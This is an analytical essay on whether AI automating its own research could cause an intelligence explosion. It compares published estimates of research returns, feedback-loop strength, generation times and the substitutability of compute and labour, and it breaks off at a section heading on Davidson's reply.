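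Effort and efficiency also may not be related in the way the equation assumes. Forethought argues that they are, mainly on the basis of the history of technology. In aerospace, shipbuilding and solar panels, costs fell by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative production doubled, in some cases for decades. Long-run income per person also grew at a fairly steady rate while the number of researchers grew faster. But firms that make more solar panels learn from making them as well as from research, and Forethought concedes that most of the evidence is speculative or indirect.

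### Estimates for software

Chess has the best data, with frequent measurements of both research effort and results, so Epoch AI gives its chess estimate more weight than its others. The developers of Stockfish, a leading open-source chess program, estimate how much each update improves its rating. Epoch converted those gains into the extra computing time that would have produced the same improvement, and measured research effort by the number of tests developers ran on proposed changes. Its central estimate of *r* is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15 and a 95% interval from 0.53 to 1.12, so doubling the effort made the program about 1.8 times as efficient. However, the number of tests reflects computing as much as developers' thinking, and improving a chess engine is a much narrower problem than improving a language model.

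Epoch made similar estimates for four other kinds of software, measuring effort by the number of people publishing relevant papers. The central values of *r* were 1.4 for computer vision (programs that recognise images), 1.6 for reinforcement learning, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. All four are above 1, but none is significantly so. Epoch had only one average rate of improvement over several years for each kind of software, so it began with a wide range of possible values for *r* and narrowed the range using that single data point. This leaves no way to check whether the equation fits.

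Some of these figures also measure the wrong kind of efficiency. The number of AI researchers a lab could run depends on the compute each one uses while it works, but the vision data measure the compute needed for training, and the reinforcement learning data measure how much experience a system needs to learn. The Stockfish data measure how efficiently the program runs, which is another reason to take the chess figure seriously.

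Ho and Whitfill updated the method in 2025 and extended it to language models. Using paper counts again, they estimated *r* at 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. The language model estimate has a 90% interval from 1.07 to 3.21, which makes it the strongest piece of evidence for an *r* above 1.

The estimate of *r* depends heavily on how research effort is measured. Ho and Whitfill also calculated it from OpenAI's own inputs. They estimated that its compute spending grew by 1.3 log points a year and its staff by 0.85, and gave compute a weight of 0.67, so effort grew by 1.15 a year. Dividing efficiency growth of 1.1 by this gives an *r* of about 0.96. The equation and the technology are the same, but this is half the estimate based on the number of papers, presumably because OpenAI expanded faster than the number of papers did.

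| Source | Central *r* | Range | Measure of research effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Tests of proposed changes |
| Ho and Whitfill, computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Papers |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Papers |
| Tadepalli, AI efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Lab staff |
| Forethought, March 2025 | – | 1–4 | Several, with adjustments |
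| Forethought, August 2025 | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Vision researchers, with adjustments |

Forethought's March range combines Epoch's estimates with some rougher ones. One of these, for algorithms of all kinds, divides a median improvement of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in the number of programmers and computer science graduates. This gives an *r* of 4, which Forethought says to take with "an especially large grain of salt". The range also allows for gains that the underlying studies missed, and it assumes that hardware keeps growing. For fixed hardware, Forethought lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2.

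### From 1.4 to 4 and back to 1.2

In August, Forethought explained how it adjusted Epoch's estimate of 1.4 for computer vision. It raised the figure to include gains that training efficiency doesn't measure, then lowered it to describe a lab that has automated its research but has no new chips.

| Step | Change | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's estimate for computer vision | – | 1.4 |
| AI gets more capable as well as cheaper | × 2 | 2.8 |
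| Improvements made after pretraining | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
| No new scales of hardware to explore | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen as software improves | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The first step up accounts for a lab being able to train a better model with the same chips when it doubles its training efficiency. Forethought treats the resulting improvement in AI researchers' ability as worth 2 doublings in their number. It settles on 2 because small machine-learning experiments suggest 1.7 and studies of how productivity varies between people suggest 2.5. The next step covers fine-tuning, better prompts and software tools built around a model, which can make it more useful without another round of pretraining.

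The downward step for new scales of hardware is the largest in proportion. It removes the easy gains that researchers may have found each time they reached a new scale. Forethought estimates how much these gains have mattered by comparing two studies of image recognition. OpenAI's study tracked the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance and found that efficiency doubled every 16 months. Epoch's study did not hold performance fixed and found a doubling every 9 months. The ratio of these doubling times gives the factor of 9/16.

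The cut may need to be larger for language models. Cunningham and colleagues cite Gundlach's estimates that pretraining efficiency improved 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. In log points, the first rate is 44% of the second, compared with 56% for Forethought's factor. Using 44% in the table, with everything else unchanged, lowers the final *r* to about 0.9. This cut may be too large, since a lab whose hardware stopped growing would still be working at a very large scale.

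The last step accounts for the limit on efficiency. No software could make a pocket calculator think like an expert, so *r* must eventually reach zero. Forethought assumes that software is about ten orders of magnitude from the limit and that *r* falls from 1.7 in equal steps of 0.17, one for each order of magnitude. It allows for about three orders of magnitude of progress by 2030, which lowers *r* by 0.5.

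The distance to the limit on training efficiency is largely guesswork. Forethought compares training with human learning, which may take about 10²⁴ operations over a lifetime. If the first AI that can do all AI research takes 10²⁸ FLOP to train, it will be four orders of magnitude less efficient than a person. Human learning also falls short of the limit, because people see little data, spend most of their time on things unrelated to their work, and have brains whose signals travel slowly. Allowing for this, Forethought estimates that the limit is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the efficiency of that first AI. For comparison, the largest historical gain it found was about two orders of magnitude in three years, for models at GPT-2's level.

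The distance to the limit matters even if *r* starts above 1. If *r* starts at 1.2 and declines steadily, it would drop below 1 after one order of magnitude of progress if the limit is 6 orders of magnitude away, and after nearly three if it is 16 away. Nobody knows whether the decline would be steady. *r* could stay high for a long time and then fall sharply near the limit, or it could fall early on.

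Forethought's final estimate of *r* is close to its starting one only because large corrections happen to offset each other. The upward corrections nearly triple *r*, and the downward ones then remove about 70% of the result. Small changes in judgement can move the final figure across most of the range of interest. If greater ability is worth 1.7 doublings instead of 2, the figure is 1.0, and if it is worth 2.5, the figure is 1.5. The cut from 4 to 3 for experiments isn't based on any calculation. Forethought acknowledges this, and its range of 0.4 to 3.6 implies only about a 60% chance that *r* is above 1.

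### Weak data in a stretched model

Ho and Whitfill produced the highest central estimate for AI, but they argue that neither the data nor the equation is good enough to settle the question. Counting only papers on language leaves out ideas from other fields. Transformers, for instance, use residual connections, which carry information past some of a network's layers and owe a lot to computer vision research. Counting every vision paper would also be wrong, since many have nothing to do with language.

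Figures from the labs have the same weakness, because OpenAI also builds on academic work. The number of university researchers and their computing power have probably grown more slowly than the labs', so including them would reduce the measured growth in effort and raise *r*. It is unclear how much they should count, because an outside idea that nobody has tried at frontier scale may be of little use to a frontier lab.

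The measure of results is also weak. For language models, Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of efficiency growth, so they had to assume that the rate was constant. If reasoning models sped it up, that assumption is false and the calculation is based on a steady trend that didn't exist.

The equation would be a problem even with better data, because Jones designed it for economies in which researchers and productivity grow by a few percent a year. A lab that automated its research might increase its effort by several orders of magnitude in a few years, and the equation places no limit on how much work can go on at once. With a λ of 0.6, a million times as many researchers would make progress about 4,000 times as fast. A year's progress would then take a little over two hours, which is less time than many experiments take to run. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a version in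 which the current state of software limits how much extra researchers can add, but this version is harder to estimate.

The equation also treats enough weak researchers as equal to one strong one. Tadepalli objects that this would mean enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The historical estimates describe what happened when labs and universities added more researchers, whereas better AI would also make researchers more able. If ability counts for much more than numbers, the true *r* for AI could be well above the historical one. However, Ho and Whitfill note that treating intelligence rather than efficiency as the output of research could lower *r*, because intelligence has plausibly grown more slowly.

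Chan and colleagues read the same estimates more favourably, concluding that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an intelligence explosion, though they acknowledge the limited data and the stylised model. Their case relies on the paper-based figures of 1.2 to 1.9. The lab-based figure of 0.96 and the chess figure of 0.83 are at least as well founded, so the evidence is better described as centred near 1, with too much error to tell whether *r* is above or below it. The evidence does make a value like the economy's 0.3 look unlikely for software, at least while hardware keeps growing.

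### Experiments that could narrow the range

Labs could remove some of the uncertainty by publishing figures they already have. Cunningham and colleagues ask for staff numbers, split by seniority and between researchers and engineers, and for yearly research spending along with a price index constructed by the lab. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. These figures would measure much of the research effort behind each gain, but would not capture ideas that labs get from outside.

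Ho and Whitfill propose experiments to measure, among other things, how much past progress came from better data. Patel and Han have since tested this with small models. If better data explained most of the progress, Ho and Whitfill might consider a software intelligence explosion less likely. They also propose randomising researchers' compute budgets, much as Cunningham and colleagues do, and checking whether methods found in small training runs still work in large ones. That last check requires enough compute for a frontier training run, so only a handful of companies could do it in full.

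If a lab doubled the size of randomly chosen teams for six months, it would learn how much faster the larger teams worked, which depends mostly on λ. It would learn little about β, because six months is too short for ideas to become noticeably harder to find. To measure β, a lab could keep one team's size and compute fixed for several years and record how its yearly percentage gains shrank as the software improved. The team could not use newer AI tools during that time, because they would increase its research effort.

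## Whether rising cost means that self-improvement slows down

Capability grows with the logarithm of effective compute, so each equal gain takes a multiple of the effort that the last one took. Many sceptics conclude that progress would slow down even if AI systems took over all the research, because the systems would face the same growth in effort as people do.

People who expect an intelligence explosion mostly accept that capability grows with the logarithm of effective compute. For example, Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* counts a 1,000-fold increase in effective compute as one step in capability, about the size of the gap between GPT generations. They reject the conclusion that self-improvement will slow down, because that also depends on how much more research an AI does when it becomes more capable.

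### Versions of the sceptical argument

Princeton's centre for technology policy, CITP, published an early version of this argument. Its author supposes that extra computing brings diminishing returns in machine design, as it does in chess, and that a machine improves itself at a speed proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence. A machine with an intelligence of 1,000 would then improve only three times as fast as one with an intelligence of 10. Over a time *T*, intelligence would grow roughly in proportion to *T* × log *T*, which is barely faster than a straight line. The author concedes that nobody can know whether machine design works this way, but puts the burden of proof on those who expect an intelligence explosion.

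A person's chance of answering a typical IQ question correctly rises from 10% to 90% over about 50 IQ points. A model's score on a typical benchmark rises from 10% to 90% with roughly ten times as much effective compute. If these two ranges represent the same gain in ability, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 50 IQ points. Raising a model's IQ from 100 to 1,000 would then take 18 tenfold increases, probably more than better chips, better algorithms and more electricity could supply together. Even if compute grew faster than exponentially, IQ might rise only slightly faster than linearly.

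The exchange rate is a guess, and anything from 25 to 100 points is plausible. On unpublished questions from Maxim Lott's TrackingAI project, models gained only 15 to 20 points a year while effective compute grew perhaps tenfold a year. Speeding up AI research doesn't require an IQ of 1,000, so the rate matters less than how much faster the work would go with researchers at 190 instead of 140. That speedup can't be worked out from the exchange rate.

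El Louadi (2025) argues in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that if AI were taking over its own improvement, each gain should take less effort, but it takes more. Yearly research and development spending on AI rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on the MMLU exam fell from 16.1 percentage points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

MMLU is a poor measure for this purpose because scores cannot exceed 100%. A rise from 50% to 66.1% and a rise from 92% to 95.6% are almost equal in log-odds (0.67 and 0.64), though the first is 16.1 percentage points and the second is 3.6. The spending series combines figures from several data firms, and its last value is a projection. El Louadi also presents a smooth curve of falling prediction error as evidence that nothing has accelerated, but calculated it by putting the growth of training compute into Kaplan's power law.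 The curve would therefore look smooth however much AI had contributed to research.

Even with better data, we could not infer that self-improvement slows down just because each gain takes more effort than the last. Progress can still accelerate if the available effort grows faster than the effort required.

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, avoids this mistake in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). He also argues that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources and that ideas get harder to find. But he judges the prospects of self-improvement by the strength of the whole feedback loop, which he thinks would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects very rapid progress, and warns that he could be wrong because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. Noah Smith, who published the essay, remains agnostic because the case rests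 on many assumptions.

### The premise about research output

The missing premise is easiest to see in symbols. Let *C* be a model's capability score and *E* its effective compute:

*C = k × ln E*

The speed at which the score rises is then:

*dC/dt = k × (growth rate of E)*

The score therefore rises faster only if the growth rate of effective compute goes up, and the logarithm doesn't determine whether it will.

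Now hold hardware fixed, so that effective compute grows only through better software. In the equation from the previous section, software efficiency grows at a rate proportional to *R*^λ / *E*^β, where *R* is research effort, λ allows for duplicated work and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. (With hardware fixed, *E* and software efficiency rise in proportion.) Suppose AI does the research, and each extra point of capability multiplies its output by the same factor, e^γ:

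*R = exp(γC) = exp(γk × ln E) = E^(γk)*

The exponential cancels the logarithm. The growth rate of effective compute is now proportional to *E*^(λγk − β), which rises as *E* rises if λγk is greater than β. Dividing by β, and using *r* = λ/β, gives the condition for acceleration:

*r × γk > 1*

γ*k* is the number of times research output doubles when effective compute doubles once, and *r* is the number of times efficiency doubles when research output doubles once. Their product is the strength of the loop. If it is above 1, each doubling of efficiency leads to more than one further doubling. When capability gains take a lot of compute, *k* is small, which weakens the loop, but a large γ can make up for this.

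The sceptical conclusion follows if research output rises only in proportion to the score. Raising a model's ECI score from 150 to 159 takes about ten times the effective compute, but would raise its research output by only 6%. If *r* is 1, the next improvement of the same size takes ten times the effort, so progress slows sharply. Princeton CITP's equation relates research output to the score in this way.

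Even then, progress slows only because ideas get harder to find. If β were zero and λ were 1, the growth rate of effective compute would rise in proportion to the score, and the score would grow exponentially. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) analyzes the same equation and finds that efficiency grows doubly exponentially, meaning that its logarithm grows exponentially.

The equation behind the ECI gives some reason to expect output to multiply, at least on hard problems, because each extra point multiplies the odds of success on a task by a constant factor. On the IQ scale above, 50 points raise the success rate from 10% to 90%, which multiplies the odds by 81, so 25 points multiply them by nine. With 25 more points, a researcher who solves 1% of some class of problems would solve about 8%, or eight times as many, while one who already solves 90% would reach 99%, only a tenth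 more. Output therefore multiplies only as long as there are plenty of valuable problems that researchers still rarely solve.

The condition doesn't depend on how capability is measured. Doubling every score doubles *k* and halves γ, so their product stays the same. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), leaves open whether exponential growth in effective compute will bring linear growth in capability, exponential growth or something in between. Determining whether self-improvement slows down doesn't require settling that question, because the condition compares doublings of compute with doublings of research.

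### More copies, better researchers, or both

A lab can use a gain in efficiency to run more AI researchers on the same chips, to train better ones, or to do some of both. Suppose efficiency rises tenfold and λ is 0.6, the value Forethought uses. Running ten times as many copies would make research about four times as fast (10^0.6). Davidson assumes that training better researchers with ten times the effective compute also makes research about four times as fast, if the number of copies stays the same. If a lab got both benefits in full, research would become about 16 times as fast.

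The next improvement is also harder to find. After a tenfold gain in efficiency, the same research effort makes progress one-sixteenth as fast if *r* is 0.5, a quarter as fast if it is 1, and half as fast if it is 2. The table combines the two effects and shows the new pace of progress as a multiple of the old one.

| What a tenfold gain in efficiency brings | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
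| Output rises only with the score (150 to 159) | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.5 |
| Ten times as many copies | 0.25 | 1 | 2 |
| Better researchers, on Davidson's assumption | 0.25 | 1 | 2 |
| Both | 1 | 4 | 8 |

Capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute in every cell, by about nine ECI points for each tenfold gain, yet progress slows in some cells, stays steady in others and accelerates in the rest. The following examples assume that the first tenfold gain in effective compute takes a year. If *r* is 0.5 and the lab gets only more copies, the second takes four years and the third sixteen. If *r* is 1 and the lab gets both benefits, the second takes three months and the third about three weeks.

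Forethought's estimate of 1.2 for *r* already includes the benefit of more capable researchers, so it belongs with the row for more copies. Using it in the bottom row would count that benefit twice. A lab also can't always get the full benefit of both more copies and more capable researchers, because if it uses the gain to train a larger model, each copy takes more computing to run.

The fourfold figure has little evidence behind it. Davidson derived it from other assumptions in a model of the intelligence explosion, then checked it against a survey that asked lab researchers how much faster work would go if top experts replaced their typical colleagues. The survey, combined with Greenblatt's guess about how much compute separates typical experts from top ones, implied a factor of only 2.2. If the table used 2.2 and an *r* of 1, the lab would progress at about half its old pace with better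 researchers alone, and still at more than twice its old pace with both benefits. Davidson doubts the lower figure because it would make doubling effective training compute worth less in the model than doubling the number of copies, which seems wrong.

Greenblatt's own speculative estimates, in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, are that each tenfold increase in effective compute would allow three times as many copies of an AI, each running 1.25 times as fast, and would improve the AI's rank among human professionals 20-fold. For example, an AI equal to the 1,000th-best software engineer would become equal to the 50th-best.

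With λ at 0.6, three times as many copies make research 1.9 times as fast, and the extra speed raises that to 2.4 times. If *r* is 1, research has to become four times as fast to maintain the pace of progress. The 50th-best engineer would therefore have to do research at least 1.65 times as fast as the 1,000th-best. That sounds plausible, but nobody has measured it, and people who rank that high differ in many ways besides raw ability.

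A forum exchange collected in *All of deep's Comments + Replies* shows how much the result depends on one assumption. One contributor had assumed that the efficiency of AI labour rises in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, then switched to its square because of another person's comment, not new data. After an allowance for the computing that experiments need, the change doubled the estimated strength of the loop from 0.9, where progress fades, to 1.8, where it accelerates.

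All these figures extrapolate from differences between people. They could be too low, because the first mind to reach a new level of ability may find many ideas that nobody could have had before. They could also be too high. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that friction will slow the loop, with more repetition and waste as labs add compute and agents. This would lower λ in the equation. If λ were 0.3 and β stayed at 0.6, ten times as many copies would make research twice as fast instead of four times, and *r* would fall from 1 to 0.5.

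### How strong the loop is today

Cunningham and colleagues apply the condition to current labs. They set *r* to 1 because they estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year. For *k*, they fit a line across many models and get 6.5 ECI points for each 2.7-fold increase in compute. With these values, the loop sustains itself if one extra ECI point raises research output by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so for the loop to sustain itself, switching to Opus 4.8 would have had to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

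They roughly estimate the actual effect at 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies had then found no clear benefit from AI in engineering work. By April 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a compound gain of 9% per point, which makes the strength of the loop about 0.56.

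Even this is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues say the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and people's work is only one input to research. Their *k* is also probably too high, because it comes from a single line fitted to many models. With Ho and colleagues' central estimate of about 9 points for each tenfold increase, each point would have to raise research output by about 25%, and the strength of the loop would be 0.34.

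However, the recent gain per point could be much higher than the average over 16 points. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, each of those would have been worth 19%, which is above the 15% threshold but below the 25% one. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing, and their calculation doesn't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

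Spending gives another route to the same quantity. On Villalobos and Atkinson's estimate of how inference trades off against training, a doubling of effective compute is worth between one and two doublings in the amount of AI labour. But AI labour is only part of research. If labs divide their budgets well, its share of research spending shows how much research output depends on it, so with *r* at 1:

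*strength of the loop = (1 to 2) × AI labour's share of research spending*

If running AI researchers took a tenth of research spending, the loop's strength would be between 0.1 and 0.2, and would need to be five to ten times greater to reach 1. Naam gives the same range and links a chart of the loop's strength to Cunningham and colleagues' model. For the strength to reach 1, running AI researchers would have to take between half and all of research spending.

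No lab publishes this share, but it may be rising quickly. The share of OpenAI's research compute going to internal coding inference rose a hundredfold in six months, so it can't have started above 1%. It can't rise a hundredfold again from anything above 1%, so the recent trend is a poor guide to where it will settle. A share of spending also describes only the effect of a small increase in AI labour, and that effect could change a great deal once AI can do a whole research project.

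Estimates of today's strength thus range from about 0.1 to 0.6. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill say that their calibration is very loose and that the most uncertain link is the effect of capability on algorithmic progress. They list several ways an acceleration could fade, but find none of the evidence overwhelming and conclude that they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration".

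Another feedback loop runs through funding. A better model brings in more revenue or investment, which the lab spends on more computing. In Cunningham and colleagues' fuller model, the strengths of the software and funding loops add up, so their total could exceed 1 even if each is below 1. With the software loop at 0.56, training compute would have to supply the other 0.44, which requires each ECI point to increase the money available for training compute by about 7%. The funding loop is slower, though, because it depends on building chips and data centres.

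### Speeding up once and speeding up for good

AI can make research faster without making it keep speeding up. The table below shows how many ECI points a lab would gain each year from software alone. Every case starts at 7 points a year, the rate implied by Ho and colleagues' central estimate, and assumes nine points for each tenfold gain in efficiency and a value of 0.6 for both λ and β. In the top row, the lab hires fast enough to maintain its pace. In the other rows, hardware and human staff stay constant, and only the strength of the feedback loop differs.

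| Case | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new tool doubles productivity once | 8.9 | 7.5 | 7.2 | 7.1 |
| AI adds nothing further (strength 0) | 4.8 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Strength 0.8 | 6.3 | 5.3 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Strength 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Strength 1.2 | 7.9 | 10.4 | 15.4 | 30 |

The new tool speeds up research at first, but the lab uses up its easier ideas sooner and returns to its old pace. It stays ahead by one doubling of efficiency, which is worth less than three points. AI can therefore double researchers' productivity with almost no lasting change in the rate of progress. Progress stays faster only if productivity keeps rising.

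A loop with a strength of 0.8 is too weak to sustain itself, but it still raises the lab's gain over four years to about 20 points, compared with 11 when AI adds nothing further. Sceptics predict this pattern, in which progress slows down as AI does the research.

A strength of exactly 1 gives steady progress, which can still be very fast. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of AI that compresses ten years of human research into each year without changing the shape of the curve. This lab would then gain 70 points a year instead of 7. That pace would leave as little time for safety research and public debate as many forms of acceleration would.

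Only the last row shows sustained acceleration. Its equation predicts that the score becomes infinite after about 4.7 years. Nobody expects that to happen, and the usual reading is that something the equation leaves out takes over first. Effective compute and its logarithm become infinite at the same time, so using the logarithm makes the growth look gentler but doesn't turn sustained acceleration into a slowdown.

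### How the length of a cycle matters

The equation treats improvement as continuous, but a lab has to design, train, test and release a model before that model can help with the next. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the time this takes the generation time. If this time can't fall below some minimum, only a limited number of generations fit into any period, and each adds a finite amount. Capability then can't become infinite by any particular date, though it can still grow faster than any exponential.

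Suppose AI researchers double their own speed with each generation, so that generations take two years, one year, six months and so on. With no minimum length, infinitely many generations would fit into four years. If no generation can take less than three months, efficiency ends up doubling every three months. On a logarithmic score such as ECI, that is a steady gain of about 11 points a year, so progress stops accelerating even though each generation still doubles efficiency.

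The fastest cycles, such as an AI rewriting the software tools around a model, may take only seconds. But they improve only a small part of the system, and their gains would probably run out soon if the rest stayed the same. Progress is therefore likely to start at the pace set by human researchers, speed up as AI shortens each cycle, settle at a much faster pace once the cycles can't get any shorter, and finally level off near some limit.

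*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) includes the delay in the condition itself. Burtsev compares how much a gain in capability raises later research productivity with how much harder that gain makes further progress, and calls the ratio a reproduction number, by analogy with epidemics. In the equation used here, the ratio is again *r* × γk. Burtsev also multiplies it by the fraction of the benefit that survives testing and review and reaches the next model, so even an excellent idea from an AI doesn't contribute if nobody has time to check it.

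The delay doesn't change whether the ratio is above 1, but it limits how quickly gains can build on each other. However fast research becomes, each cycle can multiply a small lead by at most the ratio. With a ratio of 1.2 and a six-month cycle, the lead takes almost two years to double. A loop can therefore become self-sustaining well before benchmark scores clearly accelerate. Scores can also accelerate without a self-sustaining loop, because in Burtsev's basic model more money and staff speed up progress without changing the ratio.

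Labs also learn from each other, so looking at them one at a time can be misleading. Imagine two identical labs, each with a ratio of 0.6 from its own improvements and 0.5 from the other's. Neither could sustain acceleration alone, but together they have a ratio of 1.1.

### What can end an acceleration

A ratio that starts above 1 can later fall. Burtsev models a research approach that can yield only a limited amount of progress, so improvements get harder as less progress remains. If *x* is the fraction of the possible progress already made, the difficulty in the main example is 2/(1 − *x*), which rises from 2 at the start to 4 at the halfway point and 10 at 80%. With a feedback effect of 5, the ratio starts at 2.5 and falls to 1 when the lab has made 60% of the possible progress. Progress continues after that, but without accelerating. A new approach could make more progress possible and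 start the process again.

An acceleration can also end because AI improves only part of the system. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. Suppose training has two necessary stages that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts that stage's compute to almost nothing, the total falls only by half, which doubles efficiency, a gain of about three ECI points. Some components also have little room to improve. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can get at most twice as fast.

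The self-improvement loop may also accelerate only some abilities. Research on algorithms depends heavily on coding and optimisation, where a computer can check the results, and progress there could accelerate while a model's judgement in messier work improves slowly. A general capability score would then understate the acceleration in coding and optimisation, and a maths or software score would overstate progress in other abilities. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a general one, but they say it could spread to other abilities, for instance if AI found a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

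These possibilities limit what anyone can conclude from a single measurement. If a lab measured its loop's strength at 1.2, progress would be accelerating at that moment, but the lab would not know for how many more ECI points this would continue. If it measured 0.6, the strength could still rise above 1 once AI took over tasks that people now do. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* therefore recommends also tracking how the strength changes and how short the generation time can become, and suggests that governments could require frontier labs to report their generation times.

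## Limits set by experiments, unautomated tasks and data

The feedback condition in the previous section treats research effort as a single quantity, so it implies that a lab with far more AI researchers gets far more research done. A lab could have many of them. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, and that a day of research takes an AI model about 500,000 tokens. If expert-level AI takes about as much compute to run as today's models, OpenAI could run about 20 million AI researchers, give or take a factor of ten, while frontier companies now employ thousands of human researchers.

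Those AI researchers would still have to test their ideas, usually by training models and comparing them. Most of a lab's research compute already goes to work outside the final training runs, much of it experiments. If a lab went from 2,000 researchers to 20 million without buying more chips, each would have a ten-thousandth as much compute for experiments. They would have even less if the lab ran the AI researchers on chips previously used for experiments.

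### How well labour can replace compute

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution production function. For AI research it reads:

*F = [w × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − w) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))*

*F* is effective research effort, *K* is compute for experiments, *L* is labour (people and AI together), and *w* is the weight of compute, between 0 and 1. To get *F*, you raise *K* and *L* to a power, take their weighted average, and raise the result to the reciprocal of that power. The elasticity of substitution, σ, determines the power and therefore how much a shortage of one input limits the other's contribution. (This σ is unrelated to the sigmoid in earlier sections.) When σ is exactly 1, the formula is undefined, and *K*^*w* × *L*^(1−*w*) replaces it.

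Suppose compute and labour have equal weight and both start at 1, so *F* is also 1. The lab then gets 100 times as much labour and no more compute. If σ is 0.5, the inputs are complements, the power is −1, and:

*F = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/100) = 1.98*

Research doesn't even double. Infinite labour would bring the second term down to zero and *F* up to 2, and nothing could raise it further except more compute. If σ is 2, the inputs are substitutes, the power is 0.5, and:

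*F = (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)² = 30*

Here more labour always helps. The table gives the pace of research for other values of σ, as a multiple of the starting pace.

| σ | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 15 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 7.7 | 36 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | no limit |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | no limit |

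Whitfill and Wu work out what this means for a software intelligence explosion, assuming AI can fully replace human researchers. If σ is above 1, the usual condition applies, and the returns to research effort, *r*, must be above 1. If σ is exactly 1, *r* × (1 − *w*) must be above 1. Ho and Whitfill put compute's weight, *w*, at about two-thirds for OpenAI, which would require *r* to be above 3. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, so progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case a fixed staff of people could set off an explosion without any AI researchers, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

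Even with a ceiling, progress could become many times faster at a σ of 0.83 before the shortage of compute began to slow it.

### Opposite answers from the same four labs

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a lab that minimizes its costs should raise its compute per employee by σ%. They therefore compared compute per employee with the ratio of wages to compute prices, using 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year.

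The estimate of σ was 2.58 (standard error 0.34) when the input was research compute, which would make labour and compute strong substitutes. But a larger frontier model may need larger experiments, so a second version instead used the number of experiments near frontier scale that a lab can run, calculated as research compute divided by training compute. This version gave a σ of −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative value is impossible in the model, so the natural reading is zero, which would mean that extra researchers add nothing unless the lab can also run more large experiments.

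The same history can support both answers, as a hypothetical lab shows. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and the lab starts using 100 times as much of it per researcher. Compute per researcher has risen by the square of the price change, so σ is 2. But suppose the lab's frontier training runs have also grown 100-fold. An experiment near frontier scale now costs ten times as much relative to wages, yet the lab runs as many per researcher as before. It would have run fewer if labour could replace them, so σ is 0.

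The data are weakest where the two versions differ. Whitfill and Wu had one press report on how OpenAI divided its spending in 2024, which put research compute at a third of training compute, and they applied that ratio to every lab in every year. If the true ratio was constant, using the wrong value would not affect the estimates, but if it changed, both estimates could be wrong. The assumption also means that every lab can run the same number of frontier experiments in every year, so experiments per employee vary only because headcount does. Because the data hold the number of experiments fixed, an estimate of how labs adjust their experiments deserves little weight.

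The other figures are rough too. Headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job adverts and salary websites.

Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis in several ways and describe the results as qualitatively similar. The estimate for the version with frontier experiments stayed close to zero or below it. But the estimate for the version with ordinary compute fell to 1.49 when they used only the years from 2020, and to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. A value below 1 implies a ceiling, although with equal weights the ceiling at 0.89 would be about 300 times the starting pace.

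The evidence doesn't clearly favor either version. The one with ordinary compute has better data, but if it were right, adding training compute to the regression should have left σ roughly unchanged. Instead, σ fell from 2.58 to around zero. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They add that nobody knows whether the need for experimental compute grows with the size of training runs, which is the point on which the two versions disagree.

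### Davidson's reply to the compute objection

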